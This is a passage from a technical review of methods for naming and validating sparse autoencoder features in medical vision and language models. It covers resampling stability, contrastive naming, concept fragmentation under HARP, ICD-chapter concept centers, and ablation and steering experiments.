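They also compared each feature's organ similarity with the average for random groups of ten images, and 3,682 BiomedParse features exceeded that average. This is a weak test, because about half of random groups would exceed it too. A stricter test would require a feature to exceed 95% of the random groups.

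In a separate naming test, MedGemma picked each feature's description from five candidates. It chose correctly for 70 of 100 BiomedParse features and 83 of 100 DINOv3 features, compared with 20 expected by chance. Wesp and colleagues left the random network out of this test because its features lacked semantic structure, so their results don't contradict Heap and colleagues, who found the problem in naming scores. MedGemma saw the same images that the description was based on, and the wrong options described randomly chosen features, so telling a head MRI from an abdominal CT would often be enough to choose correctly. The dataset excludes disease, so the test didn't cover names like "pneumothorax".

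### Resampling the test images

A neuron's name can also depend on which images are in the test set. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this by drawing 100 new test sets from the original, with repeats allowed, and naming each neuron again on every set. Their method reports the smallest group of most frequent names that covers at least 95 of the 100 runs. If a neuron were named "calcification" 60 times, "benign calcification" 30 times, "stable calcification" 8 times and "implant" twice, the method would report the first three names, which would show that only the word "calcification" is reliable.

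On a network trained on photographs, CLIP-Dissect's names varied more between runs than those of Network Dissection, an older method that compares activations with regions people have outlined. Yan and colleagues suggest that using location information makes names more stable. CLIP-Dissect also produced more abstract names, such as "fostering".

Rare findings need far more images. For AUROC, Yan and colleagues derive a limit on the gap between a term's measured score and its true score. With $N$ terms, $n$ independent test images and a concept present in a fraction $\rho$ of them, the gap is, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, no larger than

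$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)n}}$$

For a list of 763 terms, 4,095 images (the size of VinDr-Mammo's test set) and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 0.07 if half the images show the concept and 0.36 if 1% do. A limit of 0.36 is too large to separate a good match from a poor one. Actual errors are usually smaller than this worst case, but the four mammograms of one woman are not independent, which increases the error.

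A stable name can still be wrong. If most pneumothorax images in the original set show a drain, most pneumothorax images in every resampled set will too, and a feature that detects drains can be named "pneumothorax" 100 times out of 100. The guarantee that Yan and colleagues prove also assumes that the right term is on the list and fits clearly better than the others.

### Contrasting examples

To separate things that occur together, a researcher can compare each activating image with a similar one that leaves the feature nearly silent. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, automated this. For each strongly activating image, their method finds the most similar image on which the activation is below average. If $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are the vectors of the two images, both scaled to length 1, it removes from $\mathbf{a}$ some of what they share:

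$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{a} - \gamma\,(\mathbf{a}^\top \mathbf{b})\,\mathbf{b}$$

Here $\gamma$ runs from 0, which removes nothing, to 1, which removes everything in the direction of $\mathbf{b}$. The method averages the results over many pairs, giving more weight to stronger activations, and picks the nearest term.

The photographs that most strongly activated one feature showed spiders in their webs, and methods without contrasts named it "spider". Adding paired images of spiders and insects without webs changed the name to "spider web". To test names for other features too, Bouanani and colleagues generated pictures from each name and measured how strongly they activated the feature. Activation was on average 14% higher than with names from SemanticLens, the method they extended, and 6% higher than with names from CLIP-Dissect.

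Subtracting too much creates new errors. An elephant feature was named "elephant tree", a plant, because the paired images showed other animals and the subtraction removed what elephants have in common with them. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the name was "African elephant".

This problem was worse on medical images. Bouanani and colleagues named 64 SAE features from a skin lesion model, and the activating and contrasting images had an average cosine similarity of 0.96. For a pair with that similarity, full subtraction leaves a vector $\sqrt{1 - 0.96^2} = 0.28$ times as long as the original. They scored names by how well a feature's activations correlated with a second skin model's estimate of the named concept. When the only candidate names were the dataset's eight diagnoses, full subtraction scored 12.2% and CLIP-Dissect scored 21.5%.

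Results improved when GPT-5.2 wrote additional candidate names after seeing both sets of images. With those names, half-strength subtraction scored 25.3% and CLIP-Dissect 22.9%, but each figure has a standard error of more than two points, so the order could easily be different on other features. The contrast did help in individual cases. For example, several methods named one feature "trichoscopic close-up", after a technique for photographing hair and scalp. Because the contrasting images used the same technique, subtraction led to the name "longitudinal nail streaks" instead.

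For the invented drain feature, the useful pair is two X-rays with a similar pneumothorax, one with a drain and one without. The feature is active only on the first, which rules out "pneumothorax" as its name. A researcher can find such a pair only if the dataset includes patients with an untreated pneumothorax. If every patient with a pneumothorax has a drain, the search will return some other similar X-ray, and the researcher may keep the wrong name.

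## HARP: one UMLS concept spread over many chest X-ray features

Nine of MedSAE's 21 names mention edema, which may mean that the SAE split one condition across several features. *Auditing Clinical Concept Fragmentation in Sparse Medical Vision–Language Representations*, an abstract on the website of the machine learning conference ICML, measures such splitting with a Concept Fragmentation Score (CFS). It also introduces HARP, a method that reduces the splitting by pulling the SAE's features towards UMLS concepts during training.

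Suppose 1,000 X-rays show a pleural effusion, the SAE spreads effusion evenly over 77 features, and each X-ray activates five of them. Each feature is then active on about 65 X-rays, so an auditor who inspects only one feature misses about 935 cases, even if the feature's name fits well.

### Why SAEs split concepts

The sparsity penalty encourages an SAE to split one concept into several features. Suppose a model's vector is (4, 3) for a left-sided effusion and (4, −3) for a right-sided one. An SAE could learn a general effusion feature with decoder vector (1, 0), plus (0, 1) for "left" and (0, −1) for "right". A left effusion would then need activations of 4 and 3, which add up to 7. If the SAE instead learns one feature per side, with decoder vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), the same effusion needs a single activation of 5. Both codes reconstruct the vector exactly, but the split code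 has a lower sparsity penalty and leaves the SAE without a general effusion feature.

*Glyph* (2026), which describes a system for finding patterns in clinical data, reports that TopK SAEs tend to learn only fine-grained features and neglect broader concepts, a problem it calls feature splitting. To address this, it uses Matryoshka SAEs, which put the features in a fixed order and must reconstruct the vector from the first few alone, then from progressively longer series. Because the earliest features have to work without the rest, they tend to represent broad concepts.

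Splitting can also happen within one image, when an SAE encodes each small patch separately. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that shuffling the patches leaves the usual training loss unchanged. The loss therefore does not encourage the SAE to use the same feature for neighbouring patches of one object. Their SPATIAL-SAE penalises differences between neighbours and adds a separate component for local detail. It recovered known concepts better in 288 of 300 tests on synthetic data. On real images it reconstructed fine spatial detail less accurately, which could matter for X-rays, where a pneumothorax may appear only as a thin line.

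Neither remedy uses a medical vocabulary, so a later match to a UMLS term would still be independent evidence.

### The Concept Fragmentation Score

The abstract defines the CFS in words, as the effective number of sparse features that each "supported" clinical concept uses, and gives no formula. "Supported" probably means that the concept occurs in enough examinations to measure. One natural formula reverses the entropy calculation from MedSAE, which gave an effective number of labels per feature. Let $p_{cj}$ be the share of concept $c$'s activation that falls on feature $j$. Then

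$$N_c = 2^{-\sum_j p_{cj} \log_2 p_{cj}}$$

Another common formula for an effective number is $1 / \sum_j p_{cj}^2$. The two agree when the features have equal shares, but can otherwise differ widely:

| How a concept's activation is divided | Entropy formula | Squared-share formula |
|---|---|---|
| All on one feature | 1 | 1 |
| 25% on each of four features | 4 | 4 |
| 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5% | 3.4 | 2.9 |
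| 50% on one feature, 0.5% on each of 100 others | 20 | 4.0 |

The last row has one main feature and many faint ones, and the entropy formula gives a score five times as high. An auditor therefore can't tell from a CFS of 76.9 how many features to inspect without knowing the formula.

The score also depends on which activations it counts. An X-ray with an effusion also activates features for the ribs, the heart and any tubes. If the score includes all of these, a concept with a single perfect feature will still look fragmented.

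A low score can also be misleading. If an SAE had only one feature, and it was active on every X-ray, every concept would score 1, although the feature would distinguish nothing. HARP preserved reconstruction, which rules out this extreme case, but two related findings could still share one feature and lower the score. The CFS therefore needs a second measure alongside it, such as each feature's precision.

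Features that match narrower concepts, such as loculated effusion, also raise the CFS of "pleural effusion", so the ideal score for a broad concept may be well above 1.

### Aligning a whole examination with its report

HARP takes its targets from radiology reports. It uses MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays with their reports, for training and its main test. For each study (one examination with one or more images), HARP aligns the sparse image code with the UMLS concepts in the report.

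*Ontology-Based Concept Distillation for Radiology Report Retrieval and Labeling* shows one way to obtain such concepts. Its pipeline finds medical entities in MIMIC-CXR reports with RadGraph-XL, links them to CUIs with SapBERT, and compares reports with a score that accounts for synonyms, negation and hierarchy. Whichever linker HARP uses, errors in the CUIs become errors in the learned features.

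Matching whole studies to reports avoids having to assign findings to individual features. A report may mention an effusion, an enlarged heart and a pacemaker, but it doesn't specify which active features should represent which finding. A method that aligns features one by one needs a rule for this, and a bad rule could pull every active feature towards all three concepts. If only the study's combined code has to match the report, the findings can be distributed across the features without such a rule.

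### Why hyperbolic space suits a hierarchy

HARP makes the alignment in a Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic space in which every point lies less than 1 from the centre. General concepts belong near the centre and specific ones near the edge. The distance between points $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ is

$$d(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \text{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\|\mathbf{u} - \mathbf{v}\|^2}{(1 - \|\mathbf{u}\|^2)(1 - \|\mathbf{v}\|^2)}\right)$$

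The denominator shrinks near the edge, so distances there grow. Moving from the centre to a radius of 0.1 covers a distance of 0.20, while moving from 0.85 to 0.95 covers 1.15. This leaves room for the many narrow concepts at the bottom of a hierarchy, which would crowd together in flat (Euclidean) space.

Distances in hyperbolic space also behave more like distances in a tree. In a tree, the path between two concepts in different main branches runs through the root, so its length is the sum of their distances to the root. For two points at a radius of 0.95, at right angles as seen from the centre, the hyperbolic distance is 6.6, which is 91% of the sum of their distances to the centre. In flat space, the figure is 71%.

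Mehryar and Dumontier, in *Hyperbolic Embedding of Subsumption Groups in Large-Scale Biomedical Ontologies*, describe how points in hyperbolic space tend to collapse towards the centre or the edge during training. Distance is also the same in both directions, so distance alone doesn't show which concept is the parent and which is the child. They add rules that a child should lie farther out than its parent and within a cone behind it. On three parts of SNOMED CT, their method satisfied the cone rule for 70% to 88% of pairs, compared with 33% to 43% for RDF2Vec, an older method. However, they had trained their method on that rule, so the comparison favours it.

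*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) argues for hyperbolic space because concepts form hierarchies, while models built around human concepts usually treat them as independent dimensions. But other experiments suggest that curvature alone improves results little. *HCOE* (Li, Li and Song, 2026) tested how well different embeddings predict which ICD codes are ancestors of which. Three older hyperbolic methods had F1 scores of 55.6% to 66.8%, below the 67.1% of SapBERT, which uses flat space. HCOE's own method, which combines hyperbolic space with vectors from a medical language model, reached 75.6%. In *Climbing the label tree* (2025), training on a hierarchy of labels improved results for medical images in both kinds of space, so the hierarchy may matter more than the geometry.

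### From 76.9 features per concept to 22.3

On MIMIC-CXR studies that HARP had not trained on, the CFS was 22.3, compared with 76.9 for a baseline. The baseline was not a plain SAE. It also used the medical hierarchy, but aligned features one by one in flat space. HARP thus differs from it in two ways, and the abstract reports three of the four possible combinations:

| | Flat space | Poincaré ball |
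|---|---|---|
| Feature by feature | 76.9 | Collapsed, with a worse CFS |
| Whole study | No figure | 22.3 (HARP) |

Moving to hyperbolic space without changing the level of alignment made the results worse, which suggests that whole-study alignment is essential, at least in hyperbolic space. The points representing the features may have crowded together. If all the features were about equally close to "pleural effusion", its activation could spread over many of them.

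Filling the empty cell, whole-study alignment in flat space, would show whether hyperbolic space contributes anything. If the score were also near 22, researchers could drop the more delicate hyperbolic geometry. A comparison with a plain SAE would also be useful, because the published figures don't show how fragmented the features would be without any vocabulary.

HARP's features also worked on other datasets, so HARP did more than fit the reporting habits behind MIMIC-CXR. With its features frozen after training on MIMIC-CXR, HARP lowered the CFS on three other public X-ray collections (CheXpert, NIH ChestX-ray14 and OpenI), although the abstract doesn't say by how much. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the feature activations, improved on NIH ChestX-ray14 and OpenI and performed about the same on CheXpert.

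A score of 22.3 is still high for someone who wants to read features one at a time. In the effusion example, if 22 features shared the concept equally and each X-ray activated five of them, any one feature would miss about 77% of cases. An auditor would do better to treat the whole group as the detector for effusion and measure its joint recall.

### What a match is worth after training on the vocabulary

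When a plain SAE learns a feature that matches "pleural effusion", the match is some evidence that effusion is a recurring pattern in the original model's vectors, because the SAE wasn't trained to find it. HARP is trained to agree with the UMLS, so the same match is weaker evidence. It suggests that the vectors contain enough information to predict the concept, but the model may not represent effusion separately or use it in its predictions.

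Training towards the vocabulary can also create a false match. Because reports often mention a chest drain and a pneumothorax together, HARP may align the drain features with "pneumothorax", and the match would seem correct in new patients from the same hospital.

Coverage gaps also become harder to find. A feature for a pattern that has no UMLS term may survive because it helps with reconstruction, or training may pull it towards the nearest available concept. In the second case, a researcher who counts unmatched features would underestimate how much the vocabulary leaves out.

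Still, there is a good case for accepting this drawback. A hospital that wants to know when a model has detected an effusion needs a group of features that it can find and monitor, and it can check the group against radiologists' readings. For this purpose, it matters less whether the model would have organised effusion that way without guidance. Plain SAEs also influence which features emerge. In the example of left and right effusions, the sparsity penalty produced the split, and Mencattini and colleagues show that the usual loss rests on assumptions that real images violate.

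A compromise is to guide only some of the features. Fraser and Wielopolski (2026), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tie a few chosen concepts to fixed directions and let the model learn the others without this constraint. They needed labels for less than 0.1% of examples per chosen concept. A hospital could anchor the findings it has to monitor and use the remaining features to look for unexpected patterns.

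Researchers could also test HARP more strictly by removing "pneumothorax" and all its narrower terms from the training targets, then measuring the CFS for pneumothorax. If the CFS still fell, HARP would have improved the features beyond the labels it received. To learn whether the original model uses pneumothorax, researchers would have to alter the matching features and see whether that model's predictions change.

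### Scoring a parent, a sibling or an unrelated term

An exact-match score gives every wrong name the same score. *Measuring and Aligning Abstraction in Vision-Language Models with Medical Taxonomies* (Schaper, Di Folco and colleagues, 2026) used hierarchical scores, based on a hierarchy of 117 entries, to grade the findings that five models predicted for chest X-rays. The same scores would work for feature names.

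The Hierarchical Overlap Score adds all ancestors to both the true and the predicted labels, then computes F1 on the enlarged sets. In the hierarchy, "fracture" lies below "skeletal abnormalities", which lies below "thoracic structural abnormalities". Suppose a feature detects fractures but a researcher names it "osteopenia" (low bone density), a sibling term. Each enlarged set has three labels, and the sets have two in common, so precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3. The table leaves out the root of the hierarchy, which all labels share.

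| Name for a fracture feature | Exact-match F1 | Overlap F1 | Steps apart in the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Skeletal abnormalities (parent) | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Osteopenia (sibling) | 0 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Nodule (another main branch) | 0 | 0 | 6 |

A second measure, the Hierarchical Distance Score, gives partial credit based on the number of steps. Schaper and colleagues call an error a catastrophic abstraction error when the true and predicted labels share only the root, as when a fracture is labeled a nodule.

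MedSigLIP, the model with the best exact-match F1 (22.4%), had a catastrophic error rate of 19.5%. MedCLIP, the model that MedSAE examined, had a rate of only 0.2%, but its distance score was close to zero. A model can achieve a low error rate by predicting many labels, because one of them will probably fall in the right branch. When Schaper and colleagues chose MedSigLIP's threshold to limit these errors, its error rate fell to 0.9% and its F1 to 17.9%. Likewise, a researcher who gave every feature a name from each main branch would never make a catastrophic error, so researchers need to report the error rate alongside precision.

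For feature names, it is better to report parents and siblings separately than to average their scores, because a parent term is true but vague and a sibling term is usually false. Their overlap scores differ by only 0.13 in the fracture example, and siblings deeper in a hierarchy get even more credit because they share more ancestors. Two types of breast calcification can be siblings even though one is harmless and the other may indicate cancer.

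The choice of hierarchy also affects the scores. Schaper and colleagues added the top-level categories themselves, and a different grouping would change which errors count as catastrophic. In SNOMED CT, where ascites has more than one parent, the distance between two terms can depend on the path taken between them. Researchers therefore need to choose the hierarchy and a rule for handling multiple parents before they score any names.

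## Clinical concept centers: matching language model features to ICD chapters

Hospitals produce labelled text as a by-product of billing. When a patient leaves, a physician writes a discharge summary and a trained coder assigns ICD codes to the stay. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) uses these codes to find features or directions for different kinds of disease in 11 open language models, five Qwen and six Gemma. The paper calls each one a clinical concept center.

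The SAEs came mostly from public collections, and the ICD codes served only to select and test features afterwards. A match is therefore better evidence that the model already distinguished the diseases than a match from HARP would be.

### From 14 codes per stay to one of 17 chapters

The notes come from MIMIC-IV, a large public set of hospital records. *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 14.5 codes per stay in its MIMIC-IV sample. Vaidyanathan and colleagues kept only the primary code, because the others often include entries copied from earlier stays or added for billing. They then replaced each code with its chapter, the broadest level of ICD-9, an older version of the classification, because they doubted that a model's internal vectors could separate thousands of narrow codes. This left 8,617 notes, each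 with one of 17 labels.

AHA Coding Clinic's *Guidelines for Selection of Principal Diagnosis* (1990) defines the primary code as the condition chiefly responsible for the admission. A patient with severe heart failure who is admitted for pneumonia therefore gets a respiratory label. A feature that detects heart failure counts as wrong on that patient's note, even though the note may describe the heart at length. Billing rules also affect which code comes first. According to MIMIC's documentation for its table of codes, *diagnoses_icd*, a patient with sepsis must have the infectious agent as the first code. Pneumonia can therefore fall under infectious diseases when the patient also has sepsis, and under respiratory diseases otherwise.

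Chapters also lack most of the detail a clinician would want. The circulatory chapter contains heart attacks, strokes, varicose veins and hemorrhoids, while lung cancer is listed under neoplasms rather than respiratory diseases. ICD-9 lists ascites under symptoms, but a patient admitted for cirrhosis with ascites falls under digestive diseases. A chapter label therefore can't confirm that a feature represents ascites or any other single condition. Phecodes, which group ICD codes into disease categories for research, are a possible level between chapters and individual codes.

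The published list of chapters also mislabels the code ranges from "Sense Organs" onward. It labels the ICD-9 codes for circulatory disease, 390–459, as "Sense Organs" and the respiratory codes, 460–519, as "Circulatory System". It labels the last range, 800–999, as "Symptoms", but those codes cover injury and poisoning, as the disease list of OK2SHARE, an Oklahoma health data service, confirms. The published list has no entry for injury, and its chapter counts add up to 9,217 notes instead of 8,617.

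If Vaidyanathan and colleagues sorted the notes by these ranges, most names from "Sense Organs" onward are false matches. They probably did not, because the range beside "Sense Organs" covers circulatory disease, which would easily fill the cap of 1,000 notes per chapter, and the list has only 89 notes for that entry. But the same list appears in the prompt for their steering experiments. For pneumonia (code 486), that prompt gives the model the right chapter name on one line and the right range on another.

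### How a chapter becomes a direction

For each note, Vaidyanathan and colleagues average the model's internal vector over all tokens, and an SAE turns the result into a sparse code $\mathbf{z}$. They then compare the average code of the notes in chapter $C$, the set $S_C$, with the average code of all other notes, the set $S_{-C}$:

$$\mathbf{v}_C = \mathbf{W}_d \left( \frac{1}{|S_C|}\sum_{i \in S_C} \mathbf{z}_i - \frac{1}{|S_{-C}|}\sum_{i \in S_{-C}} \mathbf{z}_i \right)$$

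The decoder $\mathbf{W}_d$ converts the difference into a direction in the model's own space. The toy SAE from the first section has decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the average code is (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) for circulatory notes and (0.5, 1.0, 0.7) for the rest. The difference is (1.5, 0, −0.2), and the direction is 1.5 × (1, 0) − 0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.38, −0.16). Feature 2 does not contribute to the direction because it is equally active in both groups, as a feature for the standard headings of a discharge summary would be. A note's score is the projection of its vector onto the direction. For a note with vector (3, 4), the score is (3 × 1.38 − 4 × 0.16) / 1.39 = 2.5.

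Because the decoder is linear, $\mathbf{v}_C$ is also the difference between the two groups' average reconstructed vectors. With a perfect SAE, it would equal the difference between the average original vectors, which doesn't require an SAE to compute. As one robustness check, Vaidyanathan and colleagues trained a new SAE on II-Medical-8B, a medical model based on Qwen, and its chapter directions had an average cosine of 0.835 with the original SAE's. The decoder's linearity weakens this check, because two SAEs that reconstruct the same vectors well should roughly agree on these directions even if they share few individual features.

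### The best single feature and the probe's ceiling

The paper measures individual features by AUC (also called AUROC), which here is the probability that a note from the chapter activates the feature more strongly than a note from another chapter. Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose features and directions on half of the notes and computed results on the other half. At each model's best layer, the best single feature reached 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen family and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma family. A linear probe on the whole vector reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the 11 models. A single feature can thus come close to the probe's AUC, though the gap is large in the weaker cases. The Gemma SAEs offered fewer candidate features, 16,384 compared with at least 65,536 for Qwen.

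A feature with a high AUC can still have low precision. Suppose 50 of 1,000 notes belong to a chapter, a feature has an AUC of 0.90, and its activations follow bell curves of equal width in both groups. A threshold that catches 40 of the 50 notes will also catch about 158 notes from outside the chapter, for a precision of about 20%.

Selecting features by chapter also penalizes precise ones. If 300 of 1,000 circulatory notes concern heart attacks and a feature is active on exactly those 300, its AUC for the chapter is only 0.65. A feature that responds loosely to anything from a cardiology ward could easily score higher. MIMIC-IV notes open with a header that includes the hospital service, such as orthopaedics, so a feature could also score well by responding to the department.

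AUC was almost equally high at every layer, including the earliest. Early layers have combined little context, so single words may be enough to tell the chapters apart. The notes also keep their "Discharge Diagnosis" section, in which the physician names the disease. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead interpret the result as a concept that persists through the whole network. Heap and colleagues found that features in random-weight networks often respond to particular words, but the baselines here include neither such a network nor a classifier that only counts words.

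### How coding errors limit the scores

Wrong labels lower the AUC of even a perfect feature. Suppose the 17 chapters are equally large and 10% of notes have the wrong chapter, with the errors spread evenly. A perfect feature would be active on 90% of the notes with its label and on about 0.6% of the others, for an AUC of 0.95. If 15% of notes had the wrong chapter, the AUC would be 0.92, which is within the probe's range. The ceiling may therefore be due to coding errors as much as to the models.

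Audits report widely varying accuracy for primary codes. For *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Clinical Coding in the Casemix System*, Azzeri, Wan Musaludin and colleagues (2026) had experts recode 445 stays at a Malaysian hospital without seeing the original codes. The original primary code was correct in 76.4% of cases overall, in 81% when the discharge summary stated a clear diagnosis, and in about 40% when it didn't. They cite a systematic review of earlier audits that found a median accuracy of 83.2%. *Achieving Robust Medical Coding in DRGs Systems* reports that review changed the primary diagnosis in only 6.61% of 133,922 cases in Greece. None of these figures is for MIMIC-IV. Merging codes into chapters also removes many errors, since a coder who picks the wrong type of heart failure still picks the right chapter.

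Some disagreements between coders come from different habits rather than errors. Shing and colleagues compared two teams that had coded the same 110 outpatient notes and found that they agreed on 73% of codes. After an auditor removed every code that the note didn't support, agreement rose only to 77%. The teams differed, for example, in how many conditions they coded and how specific their codes were. Labeling each stay with a single ICD chapter avoids most of these differences, which is a good argument for the coarse labels.

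*From Documents to Spans* (2026) points out that MIMIC-IV's coders worked from the full chart, so many codes have no support in the discharge summary that researchers receive. This probably affects secondary codes more, because a summary usually covers the main reason for admission.

Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones because they can raise a score. Both halves of the data come from the same hospital system, so a feature that tracks local habits, such as how coders handle sepsis, would also score well on the held-out half.

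### Features that are silent on the disease's name

To find out what the features respond to, Vaidyanathan and colleagues took the ten features with the highest AUC for each chapter and counted how many were active on five kinds of text. The non-clinical texts were 15 short sentences about geography, sports and food. The table gives averages over the 17 chapters for the Qwen family.

| Text | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3.5-9B-Base | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | II-Medical-8B |
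|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full notes | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Diagnosis label alone | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Chapter title | No figure | 2.4 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Notes from the adjacent chapter | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Non-clinical text | 0.013 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.004 |

Seven or eight of the ten features do not activate when the text is only a label such as "acute myocardial infarction" (a heart attack). Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the features respond to the clinical situation a note describes rather than to its vocabulary.

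The result could arise even if the features don't represent whole ICD chapters. A circulatory feature that detects heart failure should not activate on "acute myocardial infarction", a different disease in the same chapter. Text length also matters, because these SAEs activate about 100 features per token. A five-token label therefore allows at most about 500 activations, while a 3,000-token note allows about 300,000. Length can't explain everything, since the non-clinical sentences are also short and activate almost none of the features, so the features are clearly medical. But a feature for troponin tests (which measure heart damage) or for the word "cardiology" would produce the same pattern without representing circulatory disease.

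Notes from the adjacent chapter make the fairest comparison because they are full-length, but their low counts don't fit the AUC figures. If every feature were active on all notes from its own chapter and on only 6% of the others, its AUC would be at least 0.94. The reported AUC for Qwen3-8B-Base is 0.88, which would imply activity on roughly 80% of the chapter's notes. According to the paper, the 10.0 for full notes is true "by construction", so it isn't a measured rate comparable to the other rows.

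"Adjacent" also refers only to chapter order in ICD-9, where pregnancy comes just before skin disease. Comparing digestive diseases with colon cancer, which is in the neoplasm chapter, would be harder.

Most of these features do not activate on the labels themselves, so a researcher who typed vocabulary terms into the model and noted which features became active would miss them. A feature that responds to stents and blood thinners should be named for the treatment. Naming it "heart attack" would be wrong, even if the two were strongly correlated.

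In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test to features that supposedly detect reasoning. They inserted a few tokens strongly associated with each feature into text without any reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the candidate features. A language model then wrote counterexamples for the remaining features, including paraphrases that kept the reasoning but did not activate the feature. None of the features passed every test.

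Their explanation is that sparsity favours fixed cues over varied patterns. Suppose a vector contains a cue of strength 1 in one direction and an equally strong pattern spread over 100 other directions, with 0.1 in each. If the decoder vectors are perpendicular and the sparsity constant is 0.4, the best code lowers every activation by 0.2 and sets negative results to zero, which leaves the cue at 0.8 and removes the pattern. Physicians can describe a heart attack in many ways, but most of their descriptions include "troponin". Researchers could test whether the clinical features are cues of this kind by inserting "troponin" into notes about broken hips and by rewriting heart attack notes without their usual keywords.

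### Removing a feature from a coding model

Even an accurate match doesn't show that the model uses the feature. An earlier project tested use by removing features. Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), in *Beyond Label Attention*, trained SAEs on the token vectors of a language model that assigns ICD codes to notes. For a feature with activation $f_i$ and decoder vector $\mathbf{h}_i$, they replaced the token's vector $\mathbf{x}$ with

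$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x} - f_i \mathbf{h}_i$$

and recorded how far the probability of each code fell. They matched the feature to the codes that fell most. If removing a feature lowers "postoperative wound infection" from 0.80 to 0.30 and barely changes other codes, the match rests on what the model does with the feature.

This helped explain why the coding model sometimes gave weight to words like "and" when it assigned a code. For 91% of such words, the assigned code was among the top ten codes for at least one strongly active feature. This fell to 61% when Wu and colleagues treated the raw numbers in each word's vector as features, and to 37% with a random encoder. A language model's vector for "and" contains information from the surrounding words, so the word can affect the choice of code even though it has no medical meaning.

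In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues set one feature at a time to a high value on blank input. For one type of SAE, 928 features between them raised the predicted probability of 3,449 codes by at least 0.5. They conclude that the features probably represent broader concepts than the codes do, which supports the later choice of chapters. But training a model to predict codes encourages it to organise its vectors around them. This concern is stronger for models whose input consists of codes.

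### Steering towards a chapter

Vaidyanathan and colleagues added a direction, whereas Wu and colleagues had removed a feature. They gave the model a note and a list of 17 chapters, and it answered with the letter of one chapter. They added the correct chapter's direction, multiplied by a strength, at the last token before the answer and measured the change in the probability of the correct letter. They chose the layer and strength using half of the notes and tested them on the other half.

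They describe four controls:

- **Permuted labels.** They shuffled the chapter labels before building the directions, so each direction came from an arbitrary group of notes.
- **Wrong chapter.** They added the direction of a different chapter.
- **Random direction.** They added random vectors of the same length at the same layer.
- **Answer letter.** They added the vector that most directly raises the probability of the correct letter, to check that the chapter direction wasn't a disguised version of it.

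The answer-letter vector did not reproduce the effect, and its cosine with the chapter directions was close to zero (0.003 in Qwen3-8B-Base). For the letter task, the paper gives no figures for permuted labels or wrong chapters. The random directions do have figures, and they change the picture for several models:

| Model | Probability of correct letter before steering | Change with chapter direction | Change beyond random directions |
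|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.376 | +0.069 | +0.044 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 0.422 | +0.069 | +0.094 |
| Gemma-3-4B-pt | 0.099 | +0.006 | +0.041 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 0.553 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| MedGemma-4B-it | 0.483 | +0.006 | −0.003 |

Steering clearly works on the Qwen models, where the change ranged from +0.041 to +0.078. The effect was also positive on all six Gemma models, but the confidence interval includes zero for two of them. The last figure for Gemma-3-4B-pt is large mostly because random directions lowered the correct probability by 0.035, while the chapter direction changed it little.

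A good concept match at one layer is weak evidence that intervening there will change the output. In Qwen3-8B-Base, two sets of layers with nearly the same detection AUC differed more than tenfold in how far steering could move the answer (0.283 against 0.022).

The SAE also did better than expected here. At the same layer of Qwen3-8B-Base, the plain difference of average vectors never raised the probability by more than 0.003, while the SAE version reached 0.038. With a perfect SAE the two directions would be identical, so the advantage must come from what the SAE fails to reconstruct. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that the SAE leaves out components that accompany the chapter but later layers don't use.

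In a more realistic test, the models wrote their own diagnoses for 1,624 notes while steering stayed on for every token. Steering added 1.1 to 2.3 correct diagnoses per hundred cases in the three models, although the gain was not statistically significant for Gemma-3-4B-it (p = 0.08). In all three, steering toward the correct chapter did better than steering in random directions, which did better than steering toward wrong chapters. This method requires someone to know the correct chapter beforehand, which the paper justifies by pointing out that a hospital knows which department is using the system. A prompt can also supply that information, and in the letter task, telling a model that it was the matching specialist raised accuracy by 2.9 to 11.2 percentage points.

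Successful steering is weak support for a feature's name. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes a control handle, which changes the output when a researcher manipulates it, from a variable that the model itself uses to compute the answer. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found in two models that many different directions can work equally well as handles. Wu and colleagues found that setting units of a random encoder to high values changed 3,681 codes, as many as their best SAE did, but those codes identified the meaning of words like "and" only 26% of the time, compared with 89% for the SAE. The wrong-chapter and permuted-label controls are therefore the most informative for naming, so it matters that their figures are missing.

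### Patients' questions and clinicians' preferences

A feature that had only learned the format of discharge summaries would fail on other text. Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied the Qwen directions, without refitting them, to a collection of patients' questions. They report how much of the advantage over guessing remained:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{new text}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{discharge notes}} - 0.5}$$

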